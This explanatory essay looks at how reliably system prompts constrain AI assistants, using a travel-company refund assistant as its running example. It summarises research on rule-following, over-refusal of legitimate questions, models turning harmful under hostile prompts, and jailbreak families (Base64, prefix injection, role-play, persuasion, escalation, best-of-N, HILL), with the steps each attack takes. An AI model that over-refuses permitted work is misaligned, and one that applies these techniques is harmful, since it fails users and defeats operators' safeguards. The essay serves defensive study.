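Safety prompts tend to grow because people naturally respond to an incident by adding a line. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects compliance. They took the system prompt of a real text-adventure game and added between one and twenty simple rules, each requiring the model to output certain text under a certain condition. They then sent messages that met the conditions and used a program to check the replies. The conversations were short, and nothing in the test conflicted with the rules or was designed to get round them.

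All five models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates fell towards zero as the number of rules approached twenty. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. O3-mini's pass rate held up particularly well at first as rules were added.

The more rules a model has to follow at once, the more often it will break at least one. A model that follows each of twenty rules 95% of the time, independently, will follow all twenty in only 36% of its replies. Mu and colleagues suspect that too many rules also overwhelm something like a working memory. In another of their tests, adding a rule that banned a list of words made the existing cases noticeably harder for two versions of a small Llama model.

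The real system prompts in the study contained 5.1 rules on average, counting only rules that a reader could mark as kept or broken. The travel company's prompt has two. After a year of incidents it might have fifteen, and the newest rule could make the assistant less reliable at enforcing the refund limit even if it doesn't mention refunds. All five models tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well cope with longer lists. A company can check this by rerunning its old tests whenever it adds a rule.

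### When the customer wants something else

Well-meaning customers also ask for things that the system prompt rules out, usually because they have never seen the prompt. Mu and colleagues give the example of an assistant instructed to write only sales emails. A user who can't work out how to cancel a subscription asks it to email Apple's chief executive for help. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the email, while GPT-4o explained its role and offered to help with a sales message.

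That case is one of 239 that the researchers wrote by hand, using 14 realistic system prompts. Some of the user messages fit the prompt and others plainly conflict with it, but none uses a trick designed for language models. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o passed 65.3% of the cases and o3-mini passed 83.3%. DeepSeek R1 passed 46.9%, so reasoning before answering did not guarantee a high pass rate. Further training on realistic examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's pass rate from 47.3% to 66.9%, with no change to the system prompts.

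Results were worse when the conflict was as simple as possible. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation on 100 everyday writing tasks, paired with formatting instructions that could not both be followed. The system message might ask for at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. Given a single instruction, the models followed it between 74.8% and 90.8% of the time. When the two messages conflicted, they obeyed the system message, on average, between 9.6% of the time (the open model Qwen-7B) and 45.8% (GPT-4o mini). The full-sized GPT-4o did slightly worse than the mini, at 40.8%.

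Firmer wording helped somewhat. When the system message added that the model must always follow its instruction, GPT-4o's compliance rose from 47.0% to 63.8% on short prompts, but only from 35.8% to 40.7% on longer and more realistic ones. The models seldom pointed out the contradiction. Llama-70B did so most often, in 20.3% of cases, and three of the others in fewer than 3%.

Geng and colleagues then put both instructions in the user's message and attributed them to people of different standing. Of GPT-4o mini's replies that satisfied exactly one instruction, 70.0% followed a chief executive over an intern, and 77.8% followed a majority of experts over a minority. In the earlier test, 47.5% had followed the system message. A customer who truthfully writes that the airline's own policy entitles her to a full refund might therefore influence an assistant more than its operator's instructions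 do.

*Control Illusion* shows that placing an instruction in the system message gave it surprisingly little priority in models of that generation. The paper tested only formatting instructions, not safety rules, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o would have broken a refund limit half the time. A customer who asks for a short answer should arguably get one, whatever the operator's house style, and under OpenAI's current order of authority, many style choices are defaults that a user may change. OpenAI's later work with GPT-5 Mini shows that training has since advanced, although the company's tests differ too much from those in the paper for a direct comparison.

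### Staying on the job

Many system prompts restrict an assistant to one job. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote system prompts for 21 such assistants, including one that books medical appointments and one that helps bank customers. In English, each assistant received 50 questions that belonged to its job and 3,351 that did not. The second group came from a general-knowledge exam, so the appointment assistant might have to decline a question about Europe's main religion. These are the results for some of the models, as percentages:

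| Model | Accepts questions within its job | Refuses plain off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 |

The best models of 2025 followed this kind of instruction very well and still helped nearly everyone they were meant to help. GPT-4o mini turned away about 35% of the proper questions and Mistral about 27%, though both look safe in the right-hand column. Those refusals could easily harm the travel company more than an occasional answer about religion would.

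The researchers combine the two abilities in one score, the harmonic mean 2AR/(A + R), where A is the acceptance rate for proper questions and R is the refusal rate for off-topic ones. The score is low if either rate is low, so a model can't do well by refusing everything or answering everything. R averages the refusal rates for plain off-topic questions and for the same questions disguised by another model as company business. The disguised questions belong with attacks, and many models refuse them much less often, with GPT-5's refusal rate falling to 63.4%.

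Claude 3.5 Haiku shows the opposite pattern, refusing only 7.9% of the plain questions but 78.0% of the disguised ones. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and they treat this as a sign that its other safeguards may fail. Haiku's results make that doubtful, because a model that had lost track of its instructions would probably not refuse the disguised versions of the same questions. Haiku may have answered the plain questions because they were harmless, which is poor obedience but not obviously bad judgement. The test also doesn't measure how often real customers stray off topic, since few people paste exam questions into a booking assistant.

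A reminder placed after the user's message can help a model keep to its system prompt. When Lei and colleagues added a line telling the model to go back to the system prompt before answering, Llama-3.3's refusals of plain off-topic questions rose from 69.7% to 98.4%, and it still accepted 98.3% of proper ones. But the same line reduced acceptance of proper questions from 96.7% to 56.6% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 73.7% to 37.1% in Gemma-3 (27B). Both models refused more off-topic questions, mostly because they refused more questions of any kind. GPT-5 had little room to improve and hardly changed on either measure.

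Reasoning also had mixed effects, so an operator can't tell from the label "reasoning" whether a model will follow its instructions. The researchers report that reasoning versions of the Qwen-3 models were on average more likely to accept off-topic questions. With reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter version's refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 96.5% to 37.9%, but the 30-billion-parameter version's rose from 81.9% to 99.5%. In tests by Mu and colleagues, the reasoning model o3-mini followed the system prompt better than GPT-4o amid distracting material.

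### The seventh message

Most of these tests have only one or a few exchanges. Real conversations are longer, so the system prompt becomes a smaller part of the model's input, and the model's earlier replies can serve as examples of how to continue.

Mu and colleagues tested this by filling conversations with 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, before checking whether the model still followed its system prompt. When they spread the examples over many turns, their retrained version of Llama 3.1 8B became less reliable as the number of examples grew. Putting the same examples in a single message did less damage, and the number made little difference. Text length therefore can't fully explain the effect. A series of earlier replies in which the model has done something else seems to weaken its adherence to the system prompt more than a long user message does. Across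 all these cases, o3-mini passed 81.5% and GPT-4o 54.6%.

Lei and colleagues tested how a single mistake affects a model's later replies. They gave an assistant for human-resources questions a disguised off-topic question that it was likely to answer, then asked it plain off-topic ones. Llama-3.3 refused 99.6% of the plain questions in a fresh conversation, but 53.0% after the disguised one. Qwen-3 (30B) dropped from 99.9% to 80.6%, while Mistral (24B) and Gemma-3 (27B) still refused 99%. A model can also make the first mistake without being tricked. If the travel company's assistant wrongly promises the bereaved customer $150 in its third reply, that promise becomes part of the text it uses to generate the fourth.

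An operator can reduce this risk by starting a fresh conversation for each request, or by repeating the important rules near the end of the sequence. Starting fresh discards context that an honest customer may want the assistant to remember, such as a death she has already had to explain. Repeating the rules is essentially the reminder from *OffTopicEval*, so it may also bring back over-refusal.

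### A prompt against the user

The experiments described so far used prompts that asked for good behaviour or harmless restrictions. Building Humane Technology, a public benefit corporation founded in 2024, also tested prompts that asked for bad behaviour. It created HumaneBench to measure whether chatbots protect human wellbeing (Rumage, 2025). The benchmark ran 15 widely used models through 800 scenarios about issues such as body image, unhealthy attachment and strain in relationships.

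Without special instructions, the models behaved acceptably. Many scored higher when told to prioritise humane principles, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*. This is some evidence that a safety prompt can improve even a commercial model, at least on a graded scale of behaviour, which leaves more room for improvement than a count of rare harmful messages. But when the researchers told the models to disregard people's interests, 10 of the 15 began to behave harmfully. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* lists four that continued to behave well: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. That count depends on the round of testing. *Can AI Be Humane?*, a page for an event about the results, puts it at three of 14.

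HumaneBench evaluates single replies. *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, by one of HumaneBench's developers, acknowledges that other methods are needed to find out whether a chatbot fosters dependence over a relationship. A model that passes could therefore still serve a lonely user badly over several months.

Most of the models followed instructions so readily that a short prompt could improve their behaviour or ruin it. This matters to ordinary users because they don't write the system prompt and usually can't see it. The travel company's manager might add a line telling the assistant to discourage refund requests and not to mention that staff can approve larger sums. The bereaved customer would then lose her $400 because the assistant followed its system prompt. Her protection would have to come from the model's training, which in four of the models was strong enough to resist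 an instruction to ignore the user's interests.

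## Why success with ordinary users says little about attackers

Suppose the travel company runs a trial of its own. Over a month 10,000 customers ask about refunds, and staff who read the conversations find ten in which the assistant approved more than $100 by itself. The manager now has a failure rate of 0.1%. It is a good guide to next month's mistakes, since next month's customers will probably resemble this month's. It is a very poor guide to how a thief would fare, and the reasons form a short argument:

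1. A trial with ordinary users samples the messages they happen to send.
2. An attacker picks messages because they make the assistant fail.
3. Such messages exist, and an attacker can find one at a bearable cost.
4. One success does serious harm, or the attacker can repeat it.

If all four premises hold, a low failure rate in the trial gives no useful upper bound on the attacker's success. The first two premises are close to definitions of a trial and an attacker. Most of the dispute is about whether messages that cause failures are easy to find and how much harm one success does. It has become less obvious that such messages are easy to find as models have improved, and the amount of harm depends on the product.

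### An average and a maximum

Write f(x) for the probability that the assistant breaks its refund rule on receiving message x, and D(x) for the share of ordinary messages that are x. The trial estimates the average

F = Σ D(x) f(x),

where the sum runs over every possible message. The attacker cares about the largest f(x) among the messages that he can find within his budget of money, time and attempts.

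The average does limit the maximum a little. No single term can be larger than the sum, so f(x) is at most F/D(x). With F at 0.1%, a message that makes up 1% of the traffic can fail at most 10% of the time. But for any message rarer than one in a thousand, this bound exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out. A jailbreak may be a paragraph that no customer would write. The assistant could obey it every time, and the failure rate in the company's trial would still be 0.1%. The British trial's 0.09% rate of potentially harmful advice is the same kind of average.

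A small trial can miss rare failures even when nobody is attacking. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If the i-th query fails with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), which can approach 1 even when every pᵢ is tiny.

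Jones and colleagues also found a way to forecast the worst query in a large deployment from a small test. They measured the failure probability p of each test query, took the ten highest, and converted each to −log(−log p). The extreme values on this scale rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers could extend the line to larger deployments. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among as many as 90,000, and were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. An operator could use this to anticipate accidents among a million customers. It would not help much against an attacker, because the method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. The researchers acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model.

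### Whether a failing message must exist

Developers might hope to train a model until there is no failing message left to find. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, making bad behaviour rare is not enough. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

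P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability the model gives a piece of text, and P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and good components. The weight α is the bad component's share of the mixture before the model has read anything. Good safety training makes α very small.

Reading a prompt changes the weights in the way that evidence changes a belief. The odds on the bad component start at α/(1 − α), and the prompt multiplies them by P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt). So the attacker wants text that the bad component would be far likelier to write than the good one. If each sentence of it multiplies the odds by about e^β, then after roughly log(1/α)/β sentences the two components are level, and a little more text puts the bad one in charge. In the exact theorem, behaviour has a score from −1 to 1, and the bad component never scores above some negative number γ. For any α above zero and any small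 ε, some prompt of

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences brings the model's expected score below γ + ε.

Because of the logarithm, making the bad component much rarer gives the defender little extra protection. If further training makes it a thousand times rarer, log(1/α) grows by only 6.9, and with β at 5 the attacker has to add less than a sentence and a half. In their experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at between 18 and 30 and β at between 5 and 20. Those estimates put α at one in 66 million or less, yet about three sentences were enough to make Llama 2 13B behave badly.

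A second theorem shows that a safety prompt makes the guaranteed attack longer, roughly in proportion to the prompt's length, but that the attack still exists. The safety prompt is text that the good component would write, so it shifts the odds toward that component, and the attacker has to undo the shift first. In the experiment, a default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The model's own refusals have a similar effect, so an attacker who works through a long conversation needs more text in total than one who puts everything into a single message.

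The theorem is about the model alone, so it doesn't apply to the travel company's refund software, which rejects a $400 refund whatever the model says. It covers only the model's next sentence, not pages of correct instructions, and a cap on message length could rule out the attack it guarantees. The proof also builds the attack by sampling from the bad component, which no attacker can reach directly. Wolf and colleagues instead used a copy of the model that they had retrained to behave badly, and the attack still worked. They tested behaviours such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration.

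The theorem assumes that bad text keeps counting as evidence for the bad component, and this is the assumption most likely to fail in a modern chat model. Developers now train models on many conversations in which an abusive user gets a polite refusal, so bad text inside a user's message is about as likely under the good component as under the bad one, and β could shrink towards zero. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to assume a model is safe because bad outputs are very unlikely, but a weaker reason to believe that somebody can currently break a particular model.

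A defender also cannot check every message an attacker might send. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare language models with image classifiers, where researchers usually allowed an attacker to change each pixel by only a small amount. Researchers could therefore search a bounded set of attacks, and sometimes prove that none would work. With a language model, any text may be an attack. Attackers also have trouble searching so large a space, and Rando and colleagues note that people still find more effective attacks by hand than automated search does.

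### Trying again and again

The simplest way for an attacker to search is to keep trying. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1%, the chance is 9.5% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested such a crude search in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their program varied the spelling and capital letters of a harmful request at random, sent it, and repeated this until the model complied or the tries ran out. They used 159 requests and checked the apparent successes by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words, 41% with 100 varied tries, and 78% with 10,000. On GPT-4o, 100 tries cost $9 and succeeded with half the requests.

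Developers now publish their own figures for repeated tries. The next table shows three sets of results for prompt injections against Anthropic's models, as reported by The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*), VentureBeat and Schneier (*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026). The tests differ, so the rows are not comparable. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the first try.

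| Model | One try | More tries | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| | | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Success rises with more tries in every row, but more slowly than the formula predicts, because p is not the same for every target. Some goals are easy to get out of a model and some are nearly impossible, so each failure makes it more likely that the attacker has picked a hard one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of p with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, a and b. The chance of success on the first try is a/(a + b), and after n failures the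 chance on the next try is a/(a + b + n). With a = 0.4 and b = 4, values the paper uses in a simulation, the chance starts at 9.1% and falls to 2.8% after ten failures and 0.4% after a hundred.

For large n, this model makes the share of targets still unbroken fall in proportion to n to the power −a, so with a = 0.4, ten times as many tries divides that share by about 2.5. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked that this is compatible with the simple formula. In the data of Hughes and colleagues, each request followed 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, but the average success rate rose more slowly because a few requests had a tiny p and needed many more tries to succeed. Llama 3 8B had no such requests, and its average rose faster.

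Researchers disagree about whether the curve is a power law. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) tested five open models of three to nine billion parameters and found that the exponent rises with the number of tries. If that is right, extrapolating a power law from a small test will underestimate the success of an attacker who makes many tries. All sides agree that a single-try score is a bad summary. Feng and colleagues found that random text changes did worse than a rival method on the first try against GPT-4.1 mini but overtook it by the fifteenth. With 100 tries per request, they could predict the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, so operators have little excuse for reporting only the first-try rate.

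Repeating an attack tests a system less thoroughly than varying it. Sending the same message 1,000 times to a system that always gives the same answer amounts to one attempt, and *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends that testers report how many distinct responses they got. Hughes and colleagues found that 500 varied tries on GPT-4o succeeded 22 times as often as 500 copies of the plain request.

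### Feedback, shared attacks and leaked defences

A real attacker can use the model's replies to decide what to try next, which random variation does not do. Suppose a message works only if it gets ten yes-or-no choices right, such as whether to sound angry or whether to mention a manager. A random guess has one chance in 1,024 of working, so an attacker who guesses at random needs some 3,000 tries to be 95% sure of success. If the replies show whether each change brought the message closer, the attacker can start anywhere, flip one choice at a time and keep the flips that help. This takes at most eleven tries. Real replies are much noisier, but a refusal with an explanation or a partly compliant reply can still save the attacker a great many random guesses.

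Attackers also reuse each other's jailbreaks. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), programs that used feedback to choose among shared jailbreaks succeeded about 50% of the time across 15 models, even when they had only weak jailbreaks to choose from. Choosing blindly succeeded about 20% of the time.

An attacker may also know exactly how the system is defended. Security engineers assume that the enemy has the full design of the system, a rule that goes back to an 1883 work on military ciphers by Auguste Kerckhoffs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to language models, and reports that attackers who adapted to the defence broke most of the 12 defences tested. A good cipher stays secure under this rule because it relies on a secret key, which its owner can replace if it leaks, but a safety prompt has no key. It is a page of plain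 English, and collections of leaked prompts are easy to find. Anyone who reads the travel company's prompt learns that a claim of staff approval is worth trying. Keeping the prompt secret may slow the thief down, but the manager shouldn't rely on it.

### What zero failures can prove

If a test finds no failures in n comparable, independent tries, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. With a true failure rate of p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

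In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short safety prompt, and try to make it leak a secret. Willison reports that about 6,000 attempts failed. The rule of three puts the success rate of such attempts below 0.05%. That is a strong result for such a short prompt, but at a rate of 0.05%, another 1,000 emails of the same quality would have a 39% chance of causing a leak. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports zero successes against Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 test scenarios, which puts the upper bound at 2.3%.

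New tries are comparable only if they come from the same kind of attacker, with the same skill, feedback and incentive. Irarrázaval's volunteers had a puzzle to solve. Someone who expects to make money from a break-in may spend weeks on one email, and that email is not comparable to the volunteers' attempts. Willison makes much the same point, that the failed attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated approach would fail.

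The bound also applies only to new attempts against the same system doing the same kind of work. In VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate there. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

The upper bound on an attack success rate also depends on how many of the trials are independent. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Claude Code's automatic safety check. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. Counting all 720 runs gives an upper bound of 0.4%, but runs of the same scenario are very similar, and counting only the 72 scenarios gives 4.2%. Rehberger's "confused environment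 attack", which plants no instructions, later worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. Both bounds were calculated correctly, but this attack was unlike those in the test.

The travel company's own trial is poor evidence about attackers, because its 10,000 customers had no wish to break the rule, no reason to learn from the assistant's replies and nothing to gain from a second try. Even if the trial had produced no failures, the company could have claimed a failure rate below 0.03% only for customers.

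### Budgets, bans and prizes

A company can reduce n by blocking attackers before they make 3,000 tries. Suppose it closes an account after 20 suspicious messages. With p at 0.1%, a thief with one account succeeds 2% of the time. With fifty accounts, he gets 1,000 tries and succeeds 63% of the time, so the protection depends on how well the company can stop people from opening new accounts. The protection is weaker still against prompt injection, because anyone can send an email. In Irarrázaval's challenge, the limits affected the defender, who paid $500 for the model's tokens and had a Google account suspended because too many emails were arriving.

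Attackers can also practice on a different model from the one they plan to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks built on one open model succeeded on a different one for 15% of the requests. That rate is modest, but the second model's operator would have seen none of the practice. An attacker who has prepared this way may need only one message, and the operator can't ban them before they send it.

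Ehghaghi and colleagues make a more ambitious case for the defender, arguing that he should aim to make attacks harder and need not aim for perfection, because an attacker who would spend more than he stands to gain will go elsewhere. Engineers rate a safe or a cipher in a similar way, by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. The economics is surely right, but the attacks in the study needed little computing time. The more demanding ones, which use a model's internal calculations to improve a message step by step, took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes each.

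An attacker can also choose the method that takes the least effort. On the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, one method needed about 400 trillion calculations per request to reach a 50% success rate, while a set of well-known templates needed about 23 trillion. Moving from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to that one multiplied the calculations needed by 20 for the first method but by only 2.8 for the templates. Safety training made another small model harder to break with one method and easier with another. Large commercial models are much harder to break than any of these, but their work factor is still the effort required by the easiest attack that works, even if the defender never thought to measure that attack.

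The thief's gain also needs careful estimating, because he pays for the search once and can collect many times. Say he spends $5,000 to find a message that works 20% of the time, which is about how often Hughes and colleagues' successful prompts worked when sent again. If each refund is $400, he makes $80 per use on average and is in profit after 63 uses. If he then sells the message, his buyers skip most of the search. Nasr and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which a defence isn't truly secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. That seems too strict for a refund desk, where a day on a cluster might cost more than the thief could steal before somebody noticed, but about right for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

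The objection about low stakes succeeds completely. If the worst a homework tutor can do is write a rude poem for a pupil who tried hard to get one, a successful attack harms almost nobody, and the premise about serious or repeatable harm is false. The operator should then care about how well the tutor treats, on average, the thousands of pupils who only want help with fractions. The travel company was close to this position while its assistant could only talk. That changed when the company connected the assistant to the refund system, even though its customers and failure rate stayed the same.

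### Strong against attackers, weak with customers

A system that resists attackers can still fail ordinary users, most simply by refusing harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and caught some harmless requests. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but warned that the classifiers would still block some benign uses.

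A model can also resist attackers and still answer a vulnerable person badly. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, but had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of its chat product, claude.ai, while it worked on a fix in training. That update doesn't cover operators who build on the model with their own system prompts, so they have to test for the same weakness themselves.

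Even tests of two kinds of attack can give opposite results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But in tests of agents without Anthropic's extra production safeguards, it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison.

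## How jailbreaks get round a safety prompt

The thief in the travel company's chat window controls only his own messages, and which safeguard he has to get past depends on what he wants. If he wants a forbidden $400 refund, he has to get past the safety prompt, because no developer trains a model to refuse refunds above $100. If he wants malware, the company's prompt probably doesn't mention it, so he has to get past the model's trained refusals, its learned tendency to decline harmful requests in any product. Some products also have a classifier.

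Most of the jailbreak studies described here tested trained refusals, so they don't directly measure how well a safety prompt resists jailbreaks. They are still relevant because the same weaknesses that let a message past a trained refusal can also let it past a safety prompt.

### Two weaknesses in safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes for these failures. The first is that developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm all at once. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can write a message that makes them conflict. For example, the attacker can ask the model to open its reply with a phrase of cheerful agreement. The phrase is harmless, so the training to follow instructions favours writing it. Refusals hardly ever follow such an opening in the training text, so the most likely continuation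 is the forbidden answer. The attacker can also forbid the words that refusals usually contain.

The travel assistant has the same conflict. It is trained to favour helping the customer, and its system prompt may well include an instruction to leave every customer satisfied. If the thief can get it to begin a reply by confirming his $400, it becomes unlikely to take the money back in the next sentence.

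The second cause is that safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. A model first learns from a huge and varied collection of text, but its safety training uses a much smaller set of examples. GPT-4, for instance, had learned to read Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Its safety training probably contained few harmful requests in that form, so it could understand such a request without having learned to refuse it.

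A written rule can have the same gap. The company's manager wrote the rule about "refunds" with English sentences in mind, but the assistant can also read Welsh, fill in a table of booking changes and reverse a duplicate charge. A $400 request in one of those forms would cost the company just as much, but the model may not apply the rule to it.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, mostly built on these two ideas, against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The GPT models had a one-line system prompt whose only instruction was to be helpful, and Claude had none, so the attacks that worked got past refusals the models had learned in training. The researchers began with 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing and judged the replies by hand.

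When asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude with none. The cheerful opening raised GPT-4's rate to 22%. A neutral greeting gave only 6%, which suggests that the content of the opening mattered. Encoding the requests in Base64 worked 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude, and combining several tricks worked 94% of the time on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude. On 317 further requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, at least one of the three best methods worked 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. These figures include any reply on the forbidden topic, even if it was too inaccurate to use.

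Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them. That training probably also made it refuse a harmless question in the same format, and other kinds of attack still worked.

Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem, since each new ability needs its own safety training. GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly safe from the Base64 attack only because it couldn't read Base64. Their argument implies that greater ability isn't enough by itself, but safety training might still keep up with it. Combined attacks are a hard test of whether it can, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes up the second cause by combining attacks that a model can resist one at a time.

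### The main families of jailbreak

Fiction and role-play make the forbidden answer part of a story, so that refusing means breaking character. The thief might propose a training exercise in which the assistant plays an agent with no refund limit. Because the assistant now has tools, any refund it issues while playing that role is real.

Persuasion gives the model a reason to comply, such as the asker's authority or a deadline. Unlike role-play, it doesn't require the model to pretend.

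In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with a harmless request and moves towards the goal in small steps, none of which looks like the goal itself. Each reply becomes a precedent for the next. A customer who wants a $400 refund might get a $60 goodwill payment, then another for the return flight, and then ask the assistant to treat the rest of the fare in the same way.

An attacker can also disguise the request by encoding it, splitting it into pieces, replacing the words that give it away or burying it among other tasks. These disguises work against filters as well as refusals, because a classifier can't flag a message it can't decode. A related trick is to forge text that looks like the model's own reasoning.

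In automated search, a program finds the wording of the attack. In a method called PAIR, one language model writes an attack, reads the target's reply and revises the attack. The search works without a theory of why a message succeeds, and it can use techniques from all the other families of jailbreak. Defenders have used similar searches to improve the wording of safety prompts.

### Attacks that need little skill

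The psychologist Robert Cialdini is known for seven principles of persuasion, including authority, liking and commitment. He and his co-authors first tested them in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini. Half the messages used one of the principles, and the other half were controls of similar length and tone. According to Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*, persuasion raised compliance from 28.1% to 67.4% when the researchers asked the model to insult them, and from 38.5% to 76.5% when they asked how to make a restricted drug.

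Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, repeated the test on three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Across 126,000 conversations about regulated substances, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose for all three models under every persuasion principle, although two of the 21 increases were not statistically significant. The models' reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user was flattering them.

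Neither study describes a safety prompt, so both measured trained refusals. The researchers chose substances on which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the increase matters more than the 51.3% itself, which is not a typical rate for drug questions. Commitment had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. In that condition the model first answered an easier chemistry question, so the result may come more from the model's tendency to continue as it has begun than from anything like human psychology.

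Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Anyone Can Jailbreak*, a study led from the University of Nottingham, tried two simple methods on seven commercial and open models. One placed a harmful request between two harmless ones and asked the model to connect them. In the other, the user posed as a novelist doing research. The 15 tasks ranged from profanity to violence. For comparison, the researchers included Crescendo, a published method of gradual escalation. These are the success rates for five of the models, in percent:

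| Model | Crescendo | Hidden among harmless requests | Novelist's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 26.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Gemini | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Grok 3 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 100 |

The simplest method did best on most of the models, but with only 15 tasks, a single success changes a rate by almost seven percentage points. The study also doesn't show that anyone can do this, because the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, and "non-expert" describes the technique rather than the people who used it. It doesn't show which safeguard failed either, because the companies don't publish how their filters work. A successful prompt may have got past only the model's trained refusals, or a filter as well.

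*A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler attack, HILL, which turns a harmful command into a learner's questions. Instead of demanding instructions, the attacker expresses curiosity about how something works, asks for detail and may hint that the matter is hypothetical. The messages average 25 words. The researchers sent 50 of them to 22 models with no system prompt, so the attack again had to overcome trained refusals. HILL succeeded 98% of the time on Claude 4 Sonnet, 92% on GPT-4o and 18% on OpenAI's o3, all of which had refused every original command.

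Those rates probably overstate the danger. The main measure counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so a general explanation of how counterfeiters work could pass, even if a library book explains it just as well. Across the 12 models that HILL succeeded against most often, GPT-4 rated the practical detail of the successful answers at 1.38 out of 2 on average. The result still shows that rewording a request can turn a refusal into an answer, and that the new version can be something a curious student might write.

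### How current models fare

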